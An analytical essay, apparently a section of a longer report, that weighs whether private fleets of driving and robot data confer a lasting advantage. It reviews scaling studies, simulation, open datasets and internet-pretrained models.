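Holtz and colleagues offer a better explanation. Some planners produce a single best path, which is a problem when good drivers would handle the same situation differently. If half of them pass a stopped truck on the left and half wait behind it, a compromise between the two paths could hit the truck. Other planners, including those that use diffusion (a method that turns random noise into a plausible path), learn the range of possible paths and pick one.

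Holtz and colleagues trained a single-path planner and a diffusion planner in a simulator on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. The single-path planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. Waymo's models, like the diffusion planner, learn a range of possible movements, which may be why they kept improving in closed-loop tests. The demonstrations came from the simulator's rule-based driver, so human driving data could stop helping at a quite different dataset size.

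How much a driving model gains from more data can also depend on what it is trained to predict. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 70 million frames of driving. Increasing the data from 700,000 to 70 million frames reduced one model's path error by 4 percent when it learned only to copy the driver's actions, and by 34 percent when it also had to predict camera images. A second model improved by about 20 percent with or without the image task, so the effect is not general. Still, a company with a hundred times more data than its rival could gain almost nothing from it with the wrong training method.

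More data may also improve some skills and not others. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* used classifiers on models' internal signals to test how well the models predicted where other cars would go. In models that imitate human drivers, prediction stopped improving after about 10,000 scenes, while driving performance improved until about 20,000. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 20,000 scenes amount to only 50 hours. Waymo's models could use much more data than that, so the plateau probably reflects the models and the simulator more than any limit on what driving data can teach.

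More troubling, in near-collisions the imitation model's internal signals focused on the car it was about to hit only in the last second, too late to avoid it. When the researchers corrected the model's prediction of another car or made it predict a conflict, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases. The model could often plan around a danger when given the right prediction, but training on additional ordinary scenes had not taught it to make that prediction in time.

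### Rare failures and curated data

Average error can fall smoothly while dangerous mistakes remain. Suppose 99.9 percent of driving is ordinary, with an average error of 0.80 meters, and the other 0.1 percent is rare and difficult, with an average error of 5 meters. The overall average is 0.804 meters. Reducing the error in ordinary driving by 10 percent lowers the overall average by almost 10 percent, even if the model handles the rare cases as badly as before. Reducing the error in the rare cases to 0.80 meters lowers the overall average by only 0.5 percent.

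Lane keeping made up 92 percent of the driving in Naumann and colleagues' dataset. With 8,192 hours of data, the final-position error was 0.88 meters for lane keeping and 1.73 meters for turns, while the overall error was 0.91 meters, close to the lane-keeping figure. In a more extreme example, *Lao Siji* (2026) started with the model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which could keep its lane and follow another car but could not turn at intersections. Longer training brought no clear gain, and the project switched to closed-loop training aimed at steering.

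Zheng and colleagues chose two situations, out of their 23 types, that the model handled badly, and added examples of each while keeping the total amount of training data constant. For joining a main road from a side road, increasing the examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter. For the other situation, increasing them from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by a third.

Those 643 examples came from a dataset of 2 million demonstrations. To reach 2,569 by collecting at random, a company would need another 6 million demonstrations, or roughly 45,000 hours of driving, of which fewer than 2,000 would be useful. The model had seen so few examples of the situation that more of them still reduced its error quickly, although its average performance was improving more slowly with added data. The test covered only two situations and measured open-loop error, so it doesn't show how many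 crashes the added examples would prevent.

However, large amounts of varied driving data can help a model handle some rare situations that nobody thought to collect. Zheng and colleagues also removed two types of situation from the training data. Trained on 50,000 demonstrations, the model did clearly worse on these than on similar situations it had seen. Trained on 2 million, it closed most of the gap, apparently by combining skills such as driving at highway speed and steering around an obstacle.

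Removing repetitive samples can shrink a driving dataset without making it less useful. In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 1 million samples from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and kept those that added most to the variety of paths. Their model's closed-loop score was 84.5 when trained on 60 percent of the samples, compared with 84.2 on the full set, but it fell to 79.1 on 50 percent. They had deliberately shrunk the model to 300,000 parameters, and a larger one might have benefited from the discarded samples.

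NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) found a similar flattening in a model with 500 million parameters. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video clips cut the model's path error from 1.016 to 0.880 meters, but increasing it to 2 million clips cut the error only to 0.874. Every run used the same number of training steps, so the model trained on each clip fewer times in the largest set. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* reports that, for generating driving video, extra passes over the same recordings helped about as much as new recordings.

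A small curated dataset can still depend on a large fleet. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes Waymo's public dataset of rare driving situations, reports that ordinary driving makes up the vast majority of the company's logs. Waymo used rules and AI models to search millions of miles of driving for construction zones, animals on the road and other unusual events. Liu and colleagues describe how Tesla's "shadow mode" flags moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. In both cases, the fleet helps more by finding rare events than by recording more hours.

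A rival may be able to generate some of these events instead. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), further training on extra data, some of it synthetic, reduced Alpamayo-R1's collision rate in simulated rare events from 58.8 percent to 11.1 percent or less. Simulation results alone don't show whether such gains carry over to real roads.

### The missing link to crashes

Most of the large studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Waymo and Li Auto own large collections of driving data, and NVIDIA sells chips and simulation software to companies that want to use their own. These interests don't all favor the same conclusion, and the NVIDIA and Li Auto studies both report limits to what adding more data can achieve by itself. But the largest datasets are private, so outsiders cannot refit the curves, try a different model or check whether the test scenes were representative.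 University researchers mostly work with public collections such as nuPlan, which has about 1,300 hours of driving.

None of these studies measures how crash rates on real roads change with the size of the training set. Li and colleagues come closest by checking planned paths for collisions in 100 difficult scenarios. With a hundred times more data, the collision rate fell by 14 percent for the model that only copied actions and by 25 percent for the one that also predicted images. Waymo's count of closed-loop failures combines collisions with runs in which the car was merely too fast or too slow.

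Testing directly whether more data makes a driving model safer would be very expensive. Suppose a serious crash happens once in a million miles. To detect a 10 percent difference in crash rate between a model trained on all the data and one trained on a tenth of it, a company would need about 800 crashes with each, or 800 million miles per model. It would also have to put the model it expected to be worse on public roads. Comparing successive versions of a deployed fleet's software avoids that risk, but companies usually change the model, the sensors and the service area as their data grows, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the data.

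## Experiments on how robot models improve with more data

A robot that drops a cup does little harm, so researchers can have it repeat a task thousands of times and count how often it succeeds, as well as measure prediction errors. These experiments can therefore show more directly than the driving studies whether more data improves performance. As with driving, though, the largest datasets belong to companies that benefit if data proves valuable.

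### More places, not more repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, so the researchers needed robots only for the tests. They focused on two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they recorded each task in 32 places, with a different object in each. They then trained models on parts of this data and tested them in eight new places with unfamiliar objects.

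Testers scored each step of a trial, and the researchers measured how far the average fell short of a perfect score of 1. The shortfall followed a power law in x, the number of places:

Pouring water: 1.068 × x^−0.579

Placing a mouse: 1.263 × x^−0.683

At these rates, recording in ten times as many places cuts the shortfall by 74 percent for pouring and 79 percent for the mouse. Each curve is fitted to only six points, from one place to 32, which is too few to tell whether the shortfall levels off above zero. According to the formula, a score of 0.99 with the mouse would require 1,191 places, 37 times as many as the researchers used.

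Repeating a task in the same place stopped helping much after about 50 demonstrations. Performance leveled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32. If that holds elsewhere, a company that records a simple task 1,000 times at one workstation gains little from the last 950.

Lin and colleagues then applied this method to folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and in new places the trained robots succeeded in 87.5 percent of the towel trials and 90 percent of the charger trials. A rival could evidently collect a similar dataset for one simple task with little labor.

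Part of that efficiency came from images collected by others. The models started from DINOv2, a network already trained on a large set of general images, and scored 0.90 at pouring water. The same network scored 0.03 when trained only on the demonstrations. Each model learned only one task. Lin and colleagues did not test whether practice at one task helps with another, because they expected that to require data from thousands of tasks. A large private collection is most likely to be valuable for that kind of transfer between tasks.

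### GEN-0 and its 270,000 hours

In November 2025, the start-up Generalist published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which describes models trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

The smaller models could not make full use of this data. On a long task that Generalist had kept out of training, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, even with more training. Models with 6 billion parameters did better, and those with 7 billion kept improving. As with Waymo's driving logs, a company that obtained the same recordings but could afford only a small model would benefit much less from them.

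To measure the value of the data itself, Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of it and then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced next-action prediction error on all 16. The error after post-training followed a power law of the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for text, with data measured by the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining. Generalist uses the formula to forecast how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on 1 billion sequences. The formula doesn't include a minimum error, so it can't be used to predict where the gains would end.

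In blind trials on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often after post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, about 1 percent of what Generalist had. The best models, which succeeded 99 percent of the time on some tasks, combined the full pretraining set with all 550 or more hours of task data. At that point, a company with hundreds of hours of recordings of its customers' tasks still had data that general pretraining could not replace.

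Generalist also compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers, ranging from set tasks to whatever people chose to do. After further training on ten sets of long tasks, the best and worst models differed in prediction error by less than 5 percent. Models pretrained on two suppliers' recordings of free activity were within 1 percent of each other, but models pretrained on two datasets from a single supplier, one organized around skills and the other around objects, differed by about 4 percent.

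These figures suggest that suppliers are interchangeable and that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of supplier. However, they measure prediction error, and a small difference in error could mean a larger difference in success. The datasets also ranked differently on a second measure, which Generalist uses to judge whether a model is suited to further learning by trial and error. The dataset with the highest error on industrial tasks scored best on that measure. A company that runs many such comparisons learns which recordings to order, and a rival can't obtain that knowledge by buying the recordings.

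### Why the jump to GEN-1 can't be credited to data alone

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices. Its pretraining included no robot data at all. For each new task, the model then needed about one hour of robot data, from which it had to learn both the task and the robot's body. Generalist gave comparative success rates for three tasks:

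| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Several changes contributed to the rise from 64 to 99 percent. Generalist added data and computation, changed its pretraining methods, let the model learn from its own attempts, added human guidance and found new ways to run the finished model. Pretraining data less than doubled, if the figure of 500,000 hours is accurate, while failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. Even at the fastest rate that Lin and colleagues measured for any kind of variety, that much extra data would have reduced failures only to about 21 percent. The comparison is rough because hours and places are different units, but it suggests that the other changes accounted for much of the improvement.

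Training GEN-1's design on GEN-0's data would separate the effects of design and data, but the announcement includes no such test. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is easier to interpret because it compares GEN-0 without and with pretraining. It shows that pretraining helped a great deal, but not how much worse a rival with 27,000 hours of data would have done.

A robot with a 99 percent success rate can still fail often at industrial speed. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so it would fail about twice an hour. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), Generalist acknowledged that some jobs need a higher success rate and that not every task it tried had reached 99 percent.

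### Turning human movements into robot training data

In *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA study, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) estimated the motor commands that video of people lacks. Their software tracks the camera's movement and 21 points on each hand in first-person video. It expresses arm motion as changes in the wrist's position and angle, which removes the effect of the camera wearer's head movements, and converts finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand. The model learns to predict these movements from the images and a written instruction, then learns to control a real robot from demonstrations on that robot.

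The researchers pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of such video and gave each the same small set of robot demonstrations, at most 100 per task. The five tasks included drawing liquid into a syringe and separating one card from a deck. The average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the amount of video increased twentyfold. Across the five dataset sizes, error in predicting human movements closely tracked performance on the robot. Lin and colleagues had found that prediction error often did not track robot performance, which is a reason to trust the robot scores more than a smooth error curve.

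Pretraining on human video can even work better than pretraining on robot recordings. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same kind of model on one or the other, then trained both versions on the same robot demonstrations. On familiar tasks, 5,000 hours of either source produced similar errors in predicting a robot's actions, 0.0067 for human video and 0.0071 for robot recordings. On unfamiliar tasks, adding more human video steadily lowered the error to 0.0204, while adding more robot recordings left it near 0.025.

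The likely reason is that the human video was more varied. The robot recordings came from a limited number of laboratories, and robots move slowly and often stand idle. One hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in the same amount of robot data. The result is therefore evidence against repetitive robot data, not robot data in general. It also concerns prediction error, and the study's trials on a real robot compared human pretraining only with no pretraining, not with robot pretraining. Still, a company with a large archive from similar workstations can't assume that an hour of its data is more useful than an hour of video from people wearing cameras at home.

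Robot data remained important as a second step after human pretraining. In *Motus2* (2026), robots attempted five finger tasks, such as screwing in a light bulb, after the same final training. They succeeded in 51 percent of trials with human pretraining and in none without it. Adding a middle stage of training on robot data raised the success rate to 84 percent. In *EgoScale*, a similar stage used only 4 hours of robot recordings and 50 hours of people doing the same kinds of task in front of the same cameras. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. Versions that lacked either the human pretraining or the middle stage failed. The robot data may be indispensable, but almost any laboratory could collect four hours of it.

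### What the extra hours improve

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining on human video affects robot models in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. They pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of video and post-trained each model on 50 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. When the test scenes looked like the demonstrations, the best-performing design succeeded about 88 percent of the time, with or without human video. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, its success rate was 29.2 percent without human video, 49.1 percent with 100 hours and 73.2 percent with 50,000.

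The first 100 hours added 20 points, and the next 49,900 added 24. The curve had not leveled off, but each further point required far more data than the one before. A factory with constant lighting and layout may need very little of this pretraining, while a household robot would benefit much more because every customer's kitchen is different.

The researchers also tested variety separately from quantity, using two series of datasets that ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset. In the first series, the number of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours. In the second, every dataset covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Performance rose faster with added hours in the first series, because its small datasets, which had less variety, performed worse than the small datasets in the second. Lin and colleagues' finding about places and objects therefore seems to extend to pretraining across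 many tasks.

Video was much more useful when the hands in it were tracked. After the same number of training steps on the same 1,000 hours, a model that learned only to predict future images succeeded in 13.0 percent of tests with new backgrounds, while a model that also learned hand movements for about half of the video succeeded in 34.8 percent. Converting hand movements from every source to the same coordinate system raised success in a separate test from 43.2 to 52.2 percent. Some of a collection's value therefore comes from processing that a rival can apply to other people's recordings.

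*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) adds a check on real robots. Its researchers held the robot data and amount of training constant while increasing the human video in four steps to 7,831 hours. Average success on four tasks rose at every step.

### A rival with a tenth of the recordings

Dyna Robotics has used far more human video than this. It pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than 1 million hours of first-person human video and says it is aiming for 10 million. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna trained the model on four amounts of video, each ten times the last, and then post-trained each version on robot data for 14 tasks. From the least video to the most, the versions scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 percent. In the next table, the larger amount in each comparison represents the leader's data and the smaller represents an entrant's. The table also includes the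 HumanWAM models from *Open-HumanWAM*.

| Test | Leader's hours | Entrant's hours | Leader's score | Entrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-2, 14 tasks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 28% | 20% |
| DYNA-2, 14 tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 | 45% | 28% |
| DYNA-2, 14 tasks | 1 million | 100,000 | 53% | 45% |
| HumanWAM, new backgrounds | 50,000 | 5,000 | 73% | 62% |
| HumanWAM, backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height changed | 50,000 | 5,000 | 43% | 32% |

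The entrant trails by 8 to 17 points, which is a real handicap but a small one compared with a tenfold difference in data. The average is misleading for some tasks, however. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but it succeeded 90 percent of the time with 1 million hours. If that task is one of the 14 and all count equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the last 8 points. A customer who needs locks opened would then have only one possible supplier, but the difference would hardly matter to someone who needs only the other 13 tasks.

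The lockbox result is the best evidence here that a very large collection can itself create an advantage, but it covers only one task, and Dyna might have taught the same skill with more robot demonstrations. *Open-HumanWAM* shows how far robot demonstrations can replace human video. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 25 robot demonstrations per task succeeded 42.0 percent of the time, while a model with 500 hours of video and 50 demonstrations per task succeeded 37.9 percent of the time. An entrant with the smaller video collection would therefore need more than 50 demonstrations per task to keep up. The added expense grows with the number of tasks, so it would be minor for a company that sells one kind of machine but heavy for one that wants its robots to do a thousand jobs.

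### Tasks learned in minutes

Robots have continued to need less data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that can copy a task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The model keeps the demonstration in its 30-second memory while the robot works and is not trained further. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59 percent of the time. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task raised the average success rate to 83 percent.

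These tasks are simpler than folding boxes, and 83 percent is far below what a factory would accept. Generalist also changed the model's architecture and training methods during more than eight months of pretraining, so again the improvement can't be attributed to data alone.

Other developers are replacing demonstrations with instructions. The American robotics company Physical Intelligence asked its π0.7 model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed part of the job by itself and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) used OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra to plan the actions and call separate tools to move the robot. Given a few demonstrations and no additional training, the system completed 99.9 percent of a standard set of simulated tasks.

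An archive of data on one task is therefore a poor basis for a lasting advantage. Even if a company spent years recording how to fold boxes, a competitor can now train a robot to do the job with an hour of robot data. The company's archive may still help with rare failures, since none of these experiments measured improvement from 99 to 99.99 percent reliability, but it no longer keeps others from offering a usable product.

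A broad pretraining collection is a stronger competitive advantage. Adding pretraining data improved GEN-0's results on all 16 task sets, and the gains in *Open-HumanWAM* were largest in unfamiliar surroundings, where a general-purpose robot has to work. A company with such a collection can enter a new line of business with an hour of data, while a company without one would start closer to the 19 percent that GEN-0 achieved without pretraining.

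But GEN-1 and DYNA-2 got their pretraining data from people's movements, which the companies recorded or acquired, rather than from working robots. This removes the chicken-and-egg problem that Skild's Deepak Pathak described. A newcomer with enough money can start without customers, and even a large fleet of robots in use doesn't give an established company control over this data.

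## Tests of substitutes: simulation, open datasets and internet-trained models

Wearable capture lets a newcomer pretrain a robot model without a fleet of working robots. Simulation, open datasets and models trained on internet data might also replace private recordings. Their effect on competition depends partly on whether they add to a company's data or multiply it. Giving every company the same amount of extra data shrinks the leader's relative advantage, as Tucker and colleagues argued, but doubling each company's data leaves that advantage unchanged.

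### Rebuilding recorded drives

A recording of a drive can't react to the model learning from it. If the model brakes where the human driver kept going, the images still show the view from the original path, and the other cars move as if it hadn't braked. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to "stepping into a video replay".

Simulators avoid the problem by rebuilding the recorded scene in three dimensions. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of small, colored, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes and colors until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones. It can then render the street from nearby positions where there was no camera.

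*SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method to turn old drives into new training examples. The researchers started with about 100,000 scenes from nuPlan, the public driving dataset, and rebuilt the background and each vehicle separately so they could move the vehicles. They then shifted the recording car off its original path, by up to 2 meters sideways and 20 meters forward or back, which could leave it drifting out of its lane or close to a collision. Other vehicles reacted according to a standard traffic model. No human had driven from these positions, so a rule-based planner, given the exact position of everything in the scene, generated a path for the model to copy. The researchers discarded paths that led to collisions or broke traffic rules and rendered the rest as camera images.

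This gave them 237,000 simulated scenes. The table compares models trained on real scenes alone with models trained on both real and simulated scenes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. The human drivers scored 90.3 on the broad test.

| Type of planner | Difficult test, real data only | Difficult test, simulated data added | Broad test, real data only | Broad test, simulated data added |
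|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces a single path | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Diffusion | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Ranks thousands of candidate paths | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |

The gains on the difficult test probably overstate the benefit of simulated training data. The test contains 244 real scenes and 4,164 rendered with Gaussian splatting, so training on simulated data also adapts a model to the look of most of the test. The diffusion planner gained 6.3 points on the rendered scenes but only 0.8 on the real ones. On the broad test, which uses only real scenes, the gains were between 1.7 and 2.9 points.

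As in Holtz and colleagues' experiments, the results depended on the type of planner. The single-path planner started to get worse once there were as many simulated scenes as real ones, while the diffusion planner kept improving.

*SIMSCALE* also tested the method with different amounts of real data, from 10,000 to 100,000 scenes, and generated simulated scenes in a fixed proportion to each set. With 10,000 real scenes, simulation raised the difficult-test score of a small ranking planner by 22 percent and that of a larger one by 12 percent. The gains were largest at this size but did not shrink noticeably as the real data increased. An entrant therefore benefits at least as much as a leader in percentage terms. But a company with ten times as many recordings can rebuild ten times as many scenes, so this kind of simulation mostly multiplies the data a company already has.

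It doesn't require private data, however. The researchers used public recordings and released their simulated scenes and code, so an entrant can use both.

### Scenes that no car recorded

Rebuilt scenes are reliable only near the original path. *Alpamayo-R1* tested its model in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, and ignored any incident more than 4 meters from that path because the images could contain errors. To simulate a different route, or a hazard that the cameras never saw, a developer needs a model that can generate the missing parts.

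In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3. Genie 3 generates surroundings that a user can move through. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes it as running in real time at 24 frames a second and keeping a scene consistent for minutes. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then post-trained it to produce both camera images and lidar readings as Waymo's own sensors would record them. Engineers can change the weather, rearrange the traffic, or put a tornado or an elephant on the road. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into an estimate of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

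Waymo started from Genie 3 because it wanted general video to cover situations its fleet had never observed, even after nearly 200 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, most companies in the industry train such simulators only on their own road data, which limits the simulators to what those companies' cars have encountered. Waymo's reliance on general video weakens the case that proprietary sensor data is a competitive advantage.

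A rival can't easily copy the result, though, because it would need a video model as good as Genie 3, which comes from Waymo's sister company, and enough recordings from its own sensors to adapt that model. The benefit of copying it is also unclear, because Waymo's announcement doesn't report how much the simulator improves its driving, and a realistic video of an elephant doesn't show how the car would respond to a real one.

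Private recordings are harder to replace as a check on a simulator. If simulated drivers yield more often than real ones, an unsafe car will look safe, and only real traffic can reveal the mistake. Waymo runs an automated "critic" that looks for bad driving in simulation and in the millions of miles its cars cover each week. A new company can buy or download a simulator but has no comparable stream of road data to test it against.

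### Robot demonstrations written as scripts

A simulator can produce useful training data for robots without any recordings of real ones. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generated 7,433 hours of demonstrations from a library of scripted skills such as picking, pushing and folding. Each script uses the known positions of the objects to calculate where the robot's hand should go, and a motion planner fills in the joint movements. A physics simulator then tests each attempt, and the system renders only the successful ones. Random changes to the lighting, camera angles and objects add variety.

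Generating data this way takes far less time and labor than teleoperation. Eight consumer graphics cards can produce about 210 hours of data a day, enough to generate the whole dataset in about five weeks. At the reported cost of less than 0.3 cents per demonstration, all 630,000 would cost under $1,900, presumably not counting the work of writing the scripts and building the 3D objects.

The researchers pretrained their own version of π0, a 2024 Physical Intelligence model, on simulated demonstrations alone and compared it with the company's version, which had been trained on private recordings of real robots. After both received the same further training, the researchers' version had a higher success rate on 49 simulated tasks, by 5 percentage points in tidy scenes and 6.5 in cluttered ones. On real robots, its success rate was 6.2 points higher on five ordinary tasks and about equal on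 four harder ones, including folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps.

That is the most direct evidence so far that a rival can do without a leader's recordings. However, it concerns a collection from 2024, and Physical Intelligence has since released newer models. Very delicate work is also still hard to simulate. *InternData-A1* gives tying shoelaces and threading a needle as examples.

Simulated data still needs to be checked on real hardware. On simulated tasks in tidy scenes, a model pretrained on RoboCasa, an earlier simulated dataset, scored within 10 points of one pretrained on InternData-A1. On a real robot, the RoboCasa model succeeded in 23 percent of attempts to sort rubbish, compared with 90 percent for the InternData-A1 model. A developer who tested only in simulation would have missed most of the difference. These checks took only 30 trials per task, few enough for a small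 laboratory to run. Checking that a car trained in simulation will handle rare dangers takes far more real-world testing.

### What NVIDIA gives away

NVIDIA offers 1,727 hours of driving data for anyone to download under license, recorded on planned collection drives in 25 countries. Each clip comes from seven cameras and a lidar sensor, and about half include radar. The dataset is about 2 percent as large as the private collection behind the first two Alpamayo driving models, which NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) puts at 80,000 hours. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car platforms have open licensing that allows commercial use* (2026) mistakenly gives that figure for the public dataset.

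The two driving studies with fitted curves give different estimates of how much that difference matters. A model trained on 1,727 hours would have about 10 percent more error than one trained on 80,000 hours, according to Naumann and colleagues' curve. Zheng and colleagues' curve, which assumes no minimum error, implies that it would have about twice the error of the model trained on 80,000 hours. Both estimates extend the curves well beyond the amounts of data the researchers tested.

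The license is also narrower than the word "open" suggests. A company can use the data to develop a commercial product, but only for internal work on driving systems "using NVIDIA technology". It can't pass the data on, and it has to keep benchmark results confidential. The license expires 12 months after the download, and the company must then destroy its copies. These terms suit NVIDIA, which sells chips to carmakers, but they make the dataset a poor choice for a company that wants to use another supplier's hardware.

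The Alpamayo models come with much more permissive terms. NVIDIA lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them commercially, and puts no conditions on their outputs. They are too large to run in a car, so NVIDIA intends them for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on their outputs. Developers can also use them to label their own recordings. A new entrant can therefore benefit from the 115,000 hours of data used to train the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, without access to that data.

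It is uncertain how much of the value reaches users. NVIDIA reports more than 600,000 downloads but warns against treating them as evidence of production use. In August 2026, the company expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of that year or early in 2027.

The three Alpamayo models also offer some evidence on whether the extra private hours matter:

| Model | Private driving data | Parameters | Path error on difficult samples | Closed-loop score |
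|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 80,000 hours | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 80,000 hours | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | about 115,000 hours | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 |

The big improvement came between the first two models, which used the same amount of driving data. For the second, NVIDIA switched to a newer base model, added navigation instructions and let the model learn by trial and error. The third model used 44 percent more data and was more than three times as large, but path error hardly changed, and the gain in the closed-loop score was within the margin of error. Several things changed each time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that a company can improve its model a great deal without collecting more.

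### Open recordings of robots

In robotics, the quality of open data has improved faster than its quantity. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes AgiBot World, a dataset of more than 1 million demonstrations of 217 tasks by over 100 identical robots. The dataset's makers repeatedly trained a model on a small batch of recordings, watched where it failed and changed how they collected the next batch.

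OpenDriveLab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, pretrained the same robot model on AgiBot World and on Open X-Embodiment, an older pooled collection. With 236 hours of AgiBot World, the model scored 0.77 out of 1 in familiar conditions and 0.67 in unfamiliar ones. With about 2,000 hours of Open X-Embodiment, it scored 0.47 and 0.38. The result comes from a group that helped build AgiBot World, and a model may do better if it was trained on data from the type of robot used in the test.

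*InternData-A1* includes a broader comparison that uses the π0 design throughout. The last column of the table averages results from two tasks on real robots, sorting rubbish and passing a bottle.

| Robot data used for pretraining | Simulated tasks, tidy scenes | Simulated tasks, cluttered scenes | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 2.5% | not given |
| Open X-Embodiment | 32.5% | 11.0% | 38% |
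| RoboCasa (simulated) | 50.0% | 11.0% | 18% |
| AgiBot World | 52.5% | 12.0% | 55% |
| Physical Intelligence's private data | 55.0% | 20.0% | not given |
| InternData-A1 (simulated) | 60.0% | 26.5% | 75% |

Pretraining on Open X-Embodiment raised success by about 9 points over no robot pretraining. Pretraining on AgiBot World raised it by 29 points in tidy scenes, almost matching the private data, but fell 8 points short of the private data in cluttered scenes. Limited computing power may explain some of the remaining gap, because it restricted how much the researchers could train on each open dataset.

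Developers can also combine these sources. *InternVLA-A1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on AgiBot World, simulated demonstrations and human video. Such a mixture helps a newcomer with no robot data far more than a company that already has hundreds of thousands of hours of it. Making AgiBot World required a fleet of robots and people to run them, but once a company makes such recordings public, its spending lowers the cost of entry for all the others.

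### Knowledge from the internet

Many robot and driving models are already trained partly on internet data. A vision-language model learns to answer questions about images from huge numbers of pictures and texts, mostly from the web. To make it control a machine, developers first give it a way to express movement. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, with each pair giving the acceleration and how sharply the path curves. During training, the model predicts these 128 values one after another, as it would predict words. On the road, a separate module turns the model's internal signals into a smooth path. Training on recorded drives teaches the model which movements suit which scenes.

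OpenDriveLab's robot model, GO-1, can also learn from web videos that include no motor commands. One network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code, and the main model learns to predict that code. The main model then learns from robot recordings which commands produce the change.

The simplest way to measure the value of internet pretraining is to remove it. When Lin and colleagues removed image pretraining from their water-pouring model, its score fell almost to zero. The pretrained network had learned only from images, not text. A company with far more demonstrations would probably depend less on pretraining.

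The first row of the robot table shows the opposite test, in which a model kept its web training but skipped pretraining on robot data. It succeeded only 23.5 percent of the time in tidy scenes and 2.5 percent in cluttered ones. Robots evidently need both kinds of data. Physical Intelligence's π0 also started from PaliGemma, a public vision-language model, so its performance can't be credited to private recordings alone. A rival can start from the same model and only has to replace the robot data.

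In driving, a better general-purpose model can help more than extra recordings. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that replacing a general-purpose base model of 500 million parameters with one of 7 billion cut path error by 11 percent with the same driving data. The last fourfold increase in driving data had barely improved the smaller model, although that test held the number of training steps fixed.

General models also do well at explaining unusual traffic situations. On NVIDIA's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while Alpamayo 2 Super, which was trained on 115,000 hours of driving video, scored 0.433. The test grades reasoning rather than steering, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 could drive more safely. But this reasoning is part of handling rare situations, where private fleets should have their greatest advantage.

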